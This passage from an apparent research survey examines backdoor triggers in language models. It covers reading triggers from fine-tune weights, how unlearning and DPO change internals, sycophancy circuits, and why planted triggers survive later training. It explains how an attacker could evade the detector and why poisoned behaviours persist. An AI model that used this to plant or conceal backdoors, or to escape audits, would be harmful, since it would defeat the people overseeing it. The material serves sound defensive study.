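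All of these studies run the model to find the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, claims that an auditor can often read part of the trigger from the suspect model's weights alone, without running it. The auditor needs the suspect model, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about six harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base.

The idea is that a model trained to react to a certain token must have changed unusually strongly in the matrices that process this token. For each matrix $M$ in a layer $l$, Khilar subtracts the weights of a harmless reference model from those of the suspect, which gives a difference $\Delta W_l^M$. The base model supplies a typical vector $x_l[k]$ for each vocabulary token $k$ as it arrives at that layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The score of the token is

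$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{M}_l$ is either the query, key and value matrices of the layer or the input matrices of its feed-forward part. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed what these matrices compute for that token.

Taken alone, the score is almost useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated harmless models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the harmless models with each other, which gives a mean $\mu(k)$ and a standard deviation $s(k)$ for every token, and ranks tokens by how far the suspect departs from normal:

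$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method scans even-numbered layers from 0 to 8, keeps each token's highest $z$, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. In a test on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with this standardisation and none without it.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" preceded the question, they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", appeared in training with correct answers, so detecting unusual prefixes alone would often pick the wrong phrase. For "Quartz ledger:" the method returned "ledger" as the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. It found a piece of the trigger in all eight ordinary backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which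 Khilar reports separately because those models learned the question-answering task poorly.

Fourteen out of fourteen is a strong result for such small models, but the fourteen cover only six trigger phrases and one task. The token embeddings were also frozen during training, and one training example in eight carried the trigger, far more than a careful attacker might use. Khilar ran the full method only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unstandardised score ranked the trigger only between 370th and 666th. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor, either by keeping the changes it looks for out of the layers it scans or by training against the score.

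The method's most important limit for editing is that it finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that detects it. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. One Qwen model had completely lost its backdoor during later training, but the method still returned the trigger as its top candidate.

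## What does fine-tuning change, and what does it leave in place?

Khilar's reset experiment showed that fine-tuning can leave a clear trace of a trigger in weights that the behaviour doesn't depend on, so comparing weights before and after training isn't enough to explain a change in behaviour. Researchers also put parts of the original model back into the fine-tuned one and check whether the old behaviour returns. They have done this mostly with unlearning and with training against toxic language.

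### Restoring an unlearned model piece by piece

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained two open-weight models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, to unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter for LLaMA and the Olympic Games for OLMo. For each concept, they collected 6,000 passages from OLMo's pre-training data or a public replica of LLaMA's, so the models had probably learned the concept from much the same text.

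They used two common unlearning methods. Gradient Difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable, and adds a penalty if the model's predictions on other text drift from the original's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_+$ and a dispreferred one $y_-$, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

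Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In unlearning, the dispreferred response is the one that contains the unwanted knowledge.

Hong and colleagues then restored one ingredient at a time, in windows of five consecutive layers. They overwrote the feed-forward coefficients with those of the original model, or put back the original value weights, or overwrote the outputs of the attention layers with the original ones. They measured the result with a Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS), which compares logits $L$ by their mean squared error (MSE):

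$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{restored}},\,L_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{unlearned}},\,L_{\text{original}})}$$

Both errors are averages over the next 30 tokens on ten questions per concept. If unlearning produces an error of 4 and the restoration reduces it to 1, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the restoration didn't reduce the error, and a score of 1 means it fully recovered the original logits. The score covers the whole vocabulary, so recovering the original model's phrasing raises it, as does recovering the facts.

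In a stricter version of the experiment, Hong and colleagues kept the other two ingredients in their unlearned state in the restored layers and all later ones, so the restored ingredient could not indirectly repair them.

| What was restored | KRS | KRS with the other ingredients held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value weights, any layers | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
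| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Hong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors intact and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients of the last layers. If these stored outputs were easier to change than the matching that retrieves them, one would expect the opposite.

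### Why the comparison is uneven

Coefficients are activations, so those the experiment copies from the original model reflect everything that model's earlier layers computed. Restoring the value weights brings back none of this computation. It undoes the change to those weights in five layers, but the model still multiplies them by coefficients from the unlearned network.

Replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer with the original model's would give a KRS of almost exactly 1, wherever in the network the training had acted, because the final conversion to logits had barely changed (its weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original). Restoring the coefficients of the last three layers comes close to doing this, so a score of 0.8 does not show that the unlearning happened in those layers.

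The low score for value weights shows only that no window of five layers contains value changes that matter by themselves. Small changes in all 32 layers could still matter together. Hong and colleagues did not test this by restoring the value weights in every layer at once. They also did not restore the key weights in the same windows of five, which would have allowed a fair comparison with the value experiment.

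Even a real change in a coefficient has two possible sources. A coefficient depends on the dot product of a key $k$ and the incoming vector $x$. If training turns these into $k'$ and $x'$, the dot product changes by

$$k'\!\cdot x' - k\cdot x = (k'-k)\cdot x \;+\; k\cdot(x'-x) \;+\; (k'-k)\cdot(x'-x)$$

The first term comes from a changed key and the second from a changed input to an unchanged key. Hong and colleagues' attention results suggest that the input matters, because restoring attention outputs worked much better when the later coefficients could change in response than when they were held fixed. The keys that produced those coefficients were still the unlearned model's, so the improvement must have come through the keys' input.

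### Changed inputs to unchanged keys

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had already separated the two sources for toxic language rather than factual knowledge. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward memories each. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream, then picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults when their keys activate.

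They then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The coefficients of the toxic memories dropped, even though the weights hardly changed. All the weights, including the toxic memories' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions.

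The drop came from a change in the input. On the same prompts, the residual stream at layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic memories, had shifted away from the toxic keys by a fairly consistent offset. Lee and colleagues traced this offset to tiny changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive memory a slightly negative coefficient instead of zero. For example, a change of $-\Delta$ in a value vector with a coefficient of $-0.05$ adds $+0.05\,\Delta$ to the residual stream. Each contribution is small, but they add up across the tens of thousands of memories before layer 19.

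This result complicates the lesson from Hong and colleagues. In GPT-2 medium, the changes to value weights did matter, but their effect appeared as lower coefficients several layers later, so someone who restored one window of value weights could miss it. Hong and colleagues also found that as training made answers about the target concept less like the original ones, answers to unrelated questions drifted as well. An offset of this kind could explain that side effect, because a shift in the residual stream alters the coefficient of every memory whose key overlaps with the shift, whatever the memory is about.

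Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by multiplying the keys of seven toxic memories by ten. The score rose to 0.458, slightly above the model's score before DPO, and perplexity stayed about the same (23.30 against 23.34). The toxic value vectors were therefore still usable. The test is weaker evidence that DPO had worked by suppressing them, since greatly enlarging the coefficients of seven memories might also make up for toxicity that had disappeared elsewhere.

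### A few toxic memories or nearly all of them

Later work confirmed this doubt. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each original model, they then set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic memories to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these coefficients, this change should have reproduced most of its benefit, but it reproduced only 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

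The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. Value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, while coefficients shifted slightly almost everywhere. In each model, 52–58% of memories now added less in the toxic direction and the others added more, which left a small net reduction in most layers. Yang and colleagues sorted the memories that added less into four groups, by whether the value points towards or away from toxicity and whether the coefficient is positive or negative. Coefficients fell for values that point towards toxicity and rose for values that point away.

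Setting all four groups to their post-DPO coefficients lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 medium (0.139 against 0.210) and Mistral (0.138 against 0.191), and nearly as much in the other two models. This is partly because the selection leaves out every memory that DPO had made more toxic. The original value vectors stayed in place, so changing the coefficients is enough to lower toxicity. But as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the copied coefficients include the effects of any change upstream, so we can't tell from the result which weights produced them.

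The two studies also imply different classifications of DPO. It would resemble a trigger edit if it moved the residual stream away from toxic keys, even though the weights responsible are values. If it instead slightly changes how much thousands of memories write, it is more like an output edit spread over the network. Yang and colleagues' percentages favour the second description, most clearly in the newer models.

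Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes small, widespread changes because its frozen reference model discourages large departures from the original. They point to earlier experiments on synthetic tasks, where fine-tuning without such a constraint produced localised "wrappers" in late layers. The training objective may therefore affect where in the model changes occur, so results from DPO may only partly apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

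### Late layers in five languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, examined each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B for the effects of unlearning. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned each model on all 200 authors, usually in one language, and then used DPO to train it to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of them. They used a separate classifier to check whether each answer agreed with the correct one.

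Unlearning in one language often affected another. A Qwen model that had learned facts about the authors in Turkish answered 99% of the Turkish questions correctly but only 11% of the English ones. Unlearning in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. The model seems to represent a question similarly in both languages, even when it cannot answer well in one of them. Consistent with this, a model that had learned the facts in English gained 61 points on German questions when prompted to answer in English.

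Xiang and colleagues then compared the residual stream at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. Cosine similarities stayed close through the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones, which matches the location Hong and colleagues reported. Xiang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that unlearning mostly disturbs the step from a shared representation to words in a particular language.

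A second analysis complicates that reading. Principal component analysis plots vectors along the directions in which they differ most. From the earliest layers on, these plots showed the unlearned model apart from the base model, which had never seen the authors. For Chinese questions, the models before and after unlearning were also clearly apart by layer 10. Both results can be true because residual-stream vectors share a large common component. Even unrelated questions therefore have a high cosine similarity, and a small systematic shift barely lowers it. The plots emphasize differences, so they can make a small shift look large. "Early layers change little" is a safer description than "early layers do not change", and Lee and colleagues' offset shows that small changes can add up.

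The shift was also similar enough across questions to be reversible. Xiang and colleagues made a second copy of the model unlearn a different set of authors, then averaged the resulting change in the residual stream at each layer, using only English questions. Subtracting this direction in three consecutive layers of the first unlearned model recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and part of the effect carried over to other languages. Random directions of the same size helped much less. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction on the same questions whose answers they wanted to recover. The models had also learned these facts through recent fine-tuning, and knowledge from pre-training may respond differently.

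### Do the same attention heads retrieve information afterwards?

There is little evidence so far on whether individual attention heads keep their functions after fine-tuning. The best-studied case is the retrieval head, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head attends to most strongly when the model is about to write them. A head that does this for nine out of ten tokens has a score of 0.9.

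Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, but retrieval depended on them. Switching off the top 50 brought every tested model's success on the hidden-sentence task below 50%, while switching off random heads lowered it far less. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of base models with those of variants made by chat training, training on longer texts or conversion to a mixture-of-experts design. The scores of a base model and its variant had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so individual heads could change noticeably.

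Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked retrieval heads in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters, over 200 billion tokens of further training. Of the 30 strongest retrieval heads at the start, out of 1,024 heads in total, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens. Each later pair of neighbouring checkpoints shared 28 or 29. Because these comparisons are only between neighbouring checkpoints, the losses could add up, leaving as few as 17 of the original 30 at the end. Retrieval scores and the number of retrieval heads both rose during the training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where the average number of retrieval heads rose from four to seven and every earlier head kept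 its function.

However, training on long texts rewards retrieval, so it would be surprising if it destroyed these heads. The results also depend on the method used to select the heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) uses a different method, and only eight of its top 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Switching off the 32 heads chosen by the new method almost eliminated retrieval, while switching off those chosen by Wu and colleagues' score reduced it much less. A list of heads that is stable under one score may therefore omit heads that matter more for retrieval.

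Other kinds of training do create new heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines models trained to reason at length. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, steadily added heads that contribute to reasoning. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, such heads appeared and disappeared during training. Retrieval heads were stable under certain kinds of training, but this may not hold for attention heads in general.

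Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe an example closer to triggers in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice science questions that the models could answer, and added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion to the last token, and heads from layer 17 on then retrieved the answer that the opinion favoured. Ablating a few of the early heads removed most of the agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, more heads shared this function.

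The early heads carry the user's stated opinion however it is phrased. When Chen and colleagues switched from multiple-choice to free-form questions, eight of the ten strongest early heads in the Llama model stayed the same. Asking only "Are you sure?", which names no preferred answer, worked through a different set of heads that suppressed the model's original answer. Further training could therefore weaken a model's response to one kind of pressure without changing its response to another.

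### Which parts moved

Only the two toxicity studies in the table below compared the relevant weights directly, and they found that values changed almost as little as everything else. The other entries describe activations or the functions of heads, which can shift because of small weight changes many layers earlier. The table therefore supports the view that stored outputs often remain usable after fine-tuning, but not a general rule that training alters keys and spares values.

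| Study | Training | What changed | What stayed close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Unlearning of concepts | Late coefficients, attention outputs | Restoring values in any five layers made almost no difference |
| Lee and colleagues | DPO against toxicity, GPT-2 medium | Residual stream, coefficients of toxic memories | Key and value weights |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO against toxicity, four models | Coefficients of most memories, slightly | Value weights |
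| Xiang and colleagues | Unlearning of invented authors | Late residual stream, earlier layers slightly | Similarity between languages in early and middle layers |
| Wu and colleagues | Chat and long-text training | Scores of some heads | Overall pattern of retrieval heads |
| Liang and colleagues | Long-text training | Number and strength of retrieval heads | Most of the strongest retrieval heads |
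| *Thinking Sparks!* | Reasoning training | New heads, some of them temporary | – |

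## Why do trigger patterns survive fine-tuning?

Triggers often still work after further training, and even when the response disappears, the model may still recognise the trigger. Two reasons follow from the mathematics of training. Ordinary text hardly changes the weights that recognise a rare trigger, and correction has little effect on a match that is already very strong. Two other explanations are partly conjecture. Triggers may rely on circuits that the model needs for other purposes, and training may stop once a small change elsewhere has fixed the output. Some triggers do fade, even under training that never includes them.

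### Training text without the trigger

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with that weight. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, calculated these gradients for a single attention head. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the key matrix by

$$\Delta W_K = -\eta\sum_j \gamma_j\,x_j^{\top},\qquad \gamma_j=\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j}$$

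where the sum runs over the tokens of the training text. To see what this does to a trigger that the text doesn't contain, write $x_T$ for the residual stream at a trigger token and $x_m$ for the residual stream at another token that competes for the same attention. Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so what matters is how the two keys move relative to each other:

$$\Delta(k_T-k_m) = -\eta\sum_j \gamma_j\,\bigl[x_j\cdot(x_T-x_m)\bigr]$$

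If no training token resembles the trigger in the ways that distinguish it from its competitors, the dot products are close to zero, so the trigger's key keeps its advantage.

This result is exact for one step of plain gradient descent on one head, as long as the incoming vectors stay the same. How small the dot products are in a real model has to be measured, because even a nonsense phrase consists of word fragments that also occur in ordinary text. Training can also change the earlier layers that produce $x_T$, or the query matrix, which produces the reading token's query. The match will therefore probably drift somewhat, but with no particular tendency to switch off.

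The same calculation with $W_V$ in place of $W_K$ shows that the trigger token's value hardly changes either, so the trigger's absence from the training text protects the response as well as the match. Training can still change the response more easily than the match, because the last steps of the response usually use parts of the model that ordinary text also uses. Training on ordinary text can change how readily a model writes French or refuses a request, and so change what a trigger does without affecting how the model recognises it.

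### Why a strong match is slow to weaken

Suppose now that the training data do contain the trigger, paired with a different response. Take one head and one reading token, and write $a_j$ for the attention weight on token $j$. The head's average of the values is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, and $g = \partial L/\partial o$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Since $v_j$ enters the average multiplied by $a_j$,

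$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_j\,g$$

A score acts less directly, because raising one attention weight lowers the others. For the softmax, $\partial a_m/\partial s_j = a_m(\delta_{mj}-a_j)$, where $\delta_{mj}$ is 1 if $m=j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_m (g\cdot v_m)\,a_m(\delta_{mj}-a_j) = a_j\;g\cdot(v_j-o)$$

The gradient on a score thus depends on the difference between the token's value and the head's current output. When one token has nearly all the attention, the output is almost identical to that token's value, and the difference nearly vanishes. If all the other tokens share the same value $u$, then $v_j - o = (1-a_j)(v_j-u)$, and so

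$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\;g\cdot(v_j-u)$$

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the weight on "Sally" was 0.965. At that weight, the factor in front of the score's gradient is 0.034, about 1/28 of the value's factor of 0.965. The weight of 0.87 in the table below is the one Luger and colleagues measured in their Zambia example.

| Attention weight $a$ | Factor for the value, $a$ | Factor for the score, $a(1-a)$ | Ratio |
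|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.034 | 28 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Training against a triggered response therefore tends to change the value the head passes on before it changes the match. If the new value soon produces the right answer, $g$ shrinks towards zero and the score stays roughly where it was. If the value cannot change enough, for instance because other prompts depend on it, the error persists and the score keeps falling, so saturation only delays the loss of the match. The fall speeds up as the weight drops, since the factor is about seven times as large at a weight of 0.5 as at 0.965.

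Other papers agree on the algebra. Agarwal and colleagues obtained the same two gradients, and Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, recovers them from a more general result. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) also finds that a score's gradient depends on how much better or worse its token does than the attention-weighted average. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) splits the gradient for a softmax-weighted mixture into the same two parts, a direct one through the value and a "routing feedback" through the score.

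The consequences of saturation for real training are less certain. In small models trained on tasks with a computable correct answer, Agarwal and colleagues report that attention patterns settled early while the values kept changing and the predictions kept improving. Saturation would produce this result, but these models were learning a task from scratch, not being trained to correct a planted response. They also report that early in training, value gradients are usually smaller than query and key gradients. This is consistent with the formulas, because while attention is still spread out, the factor $1-a$ is close to 1 and the lengths of the vectors determine which gradient is larger.

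Vector lengths matter at high attention weights too. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the value of "Sally" adds 10 to a logit. If we measure values in units that each add 1 to that logit, and set the gradient on the logit to 1, the gradient on the value is 0.965 and the gradient on the score is $0.034 \times 10 = 0.34$. The value's gradient is then less than 3 times the score's, not 28 times. If the value were three times as long, the score would have the slightly larger gradient. The figure of 28 compares only the factors 0.965 and 0.034, so it isn't a ratio of training speeds.

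Most developers also train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If every gradient on a key matrix were 28 times smaller, Adam would largely cancel the difference. Saturation still matters when other tokens send larger gradients to the same matrix, because Adam then scales by those larger gradients and the trigger's contribution stays comparatively small. Agarwal and colleagues' analysis omits Adam, momentum, and interactions between heads.

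Saturation requires a head to give nearly all its attention to one token. But the Gaperon match is spread over many early heads, each with a small effect, and saturation gives almost no protection to a head that puts a weight of 0.1 on a trigger token. Measuring each head's attention weights on trigger tokens before and after corrective training would show how much saturation contributes.

### Feed-forward keys do not saturate

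A feed-forward layer has no softmax, so the calculation comes out differently. For a memory with key $k_m$ and value $v_m$, let $z_m = h\cdot k_m$ be the match and $c_m = f(z_m)$ the coefficient. If $g$ is now the gradient on the layer's output, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m} = c_m\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m} = f'(z_m)\;g\cdot v_m$$

With ReLU, $f'$ equals 1 for every active memory, no matter how strongly it matches. A match of 4 receives the same gradient as a match of 0.4, whereas in the attention example a score of 4 cut the factor to 0.034. In gated layers, the coefficient is a product of two factors, and the gradient on each is proportional to the other factor or to a function of it, so a strong match can increase the gradient.

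This helps explain why coefficients changed so easily in the unlearning and toxicity experiments. The gradient also passes through an active key to the incoming vector $h$, adding $f'(z_m)(g\cdot v_m)\,k_m$ to the gradient there. This gives earlier layers an undamped signal to move the residual stream away from that key, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the stream had shifted while the keys hardly changed. The formulas show that such a shift is possible, but they don't show that it caused the lower coefficients in every model.

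With ReLU, the same formulas give a feed-forward memory that responds only to the trigger a coefficient of zero on all other text. $f'$ is also zero there, so neither the memory's key nor its value receives any gradient. The memory is therefore well protected from fine-tuning until the training data include the trigger.

### Triggers that use circuits the model needs

A trigger may also survive because removing it would damage something else. Measurements show that the Gaperon triggers share heads with ordinary French or German, but the rest of this argument is conjecture. If training changed a shared head to block the trigger, the model would get worse at ordinary text in that language, and later training steps on such text would push the head back. This could happen only if the training data included enough text that depends on the head, so fine-tuning on English alone would not have this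 effect.

The strongest overlaps were in late layers, so reuse better explains why the response to the trigger survives than why detection of the trigger does. The early heads that assemble the trigger's words may well serve other purposes, but the Gaperon studies didn't establish what a model would lose if training changed them.

Sharing can also make a trigger vulnerable. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues taught four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to respond to triggers intended to be useful. A marker in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a friendly style, give a fixed identity or unlock medical answers. They trained each behaviour on 200 examples with the marker and 200 without it. On average, the markers worked 97% of the time, and the behaviours appeared without them in less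 than 2% of cases.

When Li and colleagues trained all four behaviours into one model, the behaviours stayed almost intact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 9B, the trigger for medical answers became much less reliable, although it had worked 82% of the time when trained alone. The researchers infer that the behaviours compete for shared resources, but they didn't trace the mechanism, so interference between similar markers could also be responsible. In either case, later training that changes the shared parts of the model could disturb a trigger that depends on them.

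### A small change elsewhere can be enough

Training lowers the loss, which depends only on the output. Once the output is right, training does little to change earlier layers. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the triggered one leads by 5 logits. The correct token then has a probability of 0.7%, and the error is 0.993. If training changes a late layer so that the correct token leads by 5 instead, the error falls to 0.007. Every gradient that passes back from those logits becomes about 150 times smaller, including any that reaches the part of the model that recognizes the trigger.

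*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn a good deal without any direct change to how it matches patterns. The method freezes all the attention weights and feed-forward keys and trains only selected parts of the feed-forward value matrices. The resulting models did about as well on the new tasks as fully fine-tuned ones, or better, and kept more of their general abilities. But ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and this result doesn't show that it mainly changes the values.

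Research on forgetting gives more direct evidence that training can hide an ability without removing it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) that when a model does badly on an old task after learning a new one, it has often lost its "task alignment", meaning its readiness to apply what it knows to that task. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, the first few optimization steps on a new task disrupted performance on an old one, and a little retraining on the old task restored it. Their motivating example is a Llama 2 model whose safety training seemed to vanish after fine-tuning on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient.

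In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored old abilities by changing only the prompt. They either supplied part of a correct line of reasoning or added a meaningless suffix to the instruction. The suffix is stronger evidence, because partial reasoning may reveal part of the answer. If such a suffix can restore an ability, the weights must still contain most of what the ability needs, and the original instruction has stopped activating it.

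These studies disagree about where the disruption happens. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes it to the first few tokens of the response and argues that retraining the output layers alone can reverse it. Zheng and colleagues found that the bottom layers play a crucial part, and that freezing the lowest layers and the input embeddings prevents much of the forgetting. Both could be right, since a change in an early layer can affect the first tokens of an answer. But "shallow" in this literature often refers to a position in the response, not a layer, so these results are better evidence that the change is small than that it happens in the late layers.

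Applying the results of the forgetting experiments to triggers also requires a further inference. In those experiments, the instruction stopped retrieving an ability that remained intact, so the failure was closer to a problem with matching the input than with producing the output. A trigger that no longer produces its response may have failed in the same way, or the model may still detect the trigger but have lost the connection to the response. Retraining can only partly distinguish these possibilities, because a quick return of the response shows that much of the machinery survived, but not which part.

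### Triggers that fade

Training on clean text can weaken a trigger even though the trigger never appears in it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a three-word Latin trigger in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints and training data. The trigger switched the output from English to German. In one experiment, they inserted five batches of poisoned text near the end of pre-training, then completed the original schedule with about a thousand batches of clean text, or roughly two billion tokens. The attack success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount. The backdoor was still present at the end.

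At first, the poisoned model sometimes also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed this error, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Perhaps similar phrases only barely match the trigger pattern, so a small change in the model is enough to stop them from matching. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, clean training can make a trigger more specific before making it much weaker.

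The researchers saw a much larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 harmless examples then brought the attack success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples it had been trained on. This is strong evidence that clean fine-tuning can weaken triggers.

It is weaker evidence that the model no longer recognised the trigger. In a separate check on 100 questions per benchmark, fine-tuning the same model on only 1,000 examples without poison cut its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop came from the model no longer answering with a letter. The model also refused 29% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6%. Such training changes a model's behaviour broadly, and a model that refuses more often will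 comply less after a trigger even if it still recognises the trigger.

Souly and colleagues also trained directly against the response, using German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the switch to German, and with at least 100 the trigger's success rate was below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The models and planted behaviours differ too much for an exact comparison with the 100,000 harmless examples, but the results fit the view that training against a response can disable it much faster than unrelated training. That would also help explain why, in earlier pre-training experiments that Souly and colleagues review, triggers for gibberish mostly survived later instruction and safety training, while triggers for harmful compliance mostly didn't. Safety training opposes harmful compliance but seldom addresses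 gibberish.

Li and colleagues compared how two kinds of later training affected their useful triggers. The triggers often survived fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers similar to the data used to install them. Fine-tuning on code weakened them more. When a trigger failed, the model usually responded to the marker less often rather than behaving erratically. In some models, the safety triggers were the most sensitive to later training.

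This seems to contradict the argument from absence, since code has less in common with the triggered prompts and training on it should not change how the model responds to them. The formula for the key's movement partly explains the result, because each training token contributes the product of an error signal $\gamma_j$ and its overlap with the trigger. A model that already answers general instructions well has small errors on Dolly, so its weights change little even where the overlap is large. Unfamiliar data can produce larger errors and larger changes throughout the network, and a small overlap may then be enough to disturb the trigger. The slow decay in Pythia is also consistent with this, since that model continued training on the kind of text it had already learned, though its very low learning rate may also have slowed the decay.

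The experiment can't confirm this account, because the two datasets differ in more than their similarity to the original data. Li and colleagues say that persistence also drops when later training introduces competing system instructions, and their triggers were part of the system prompt. A test that kept the prompt format constant and measured the size of the weight changes would separate the two causes.

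## How can the output of a lookup be changed while its trigger stays?

A developer who can't easily remove a trigger match can instead change what it leads to. One family of methods rewrites stored values in the weights, so the same question retrieves a different answer. Another trains the model to redirect its internal state whenever a certain topic comes up, so later layers produce noise or a refusal. Nearly all of this work deals with ordinary facts and topics rather than planted backdoors, so the trigger is usually something like the name of a landmark. Researchers check whether an edit carries over to other wordings and whether it damages other facts.

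### Finding where a model recalls a fact

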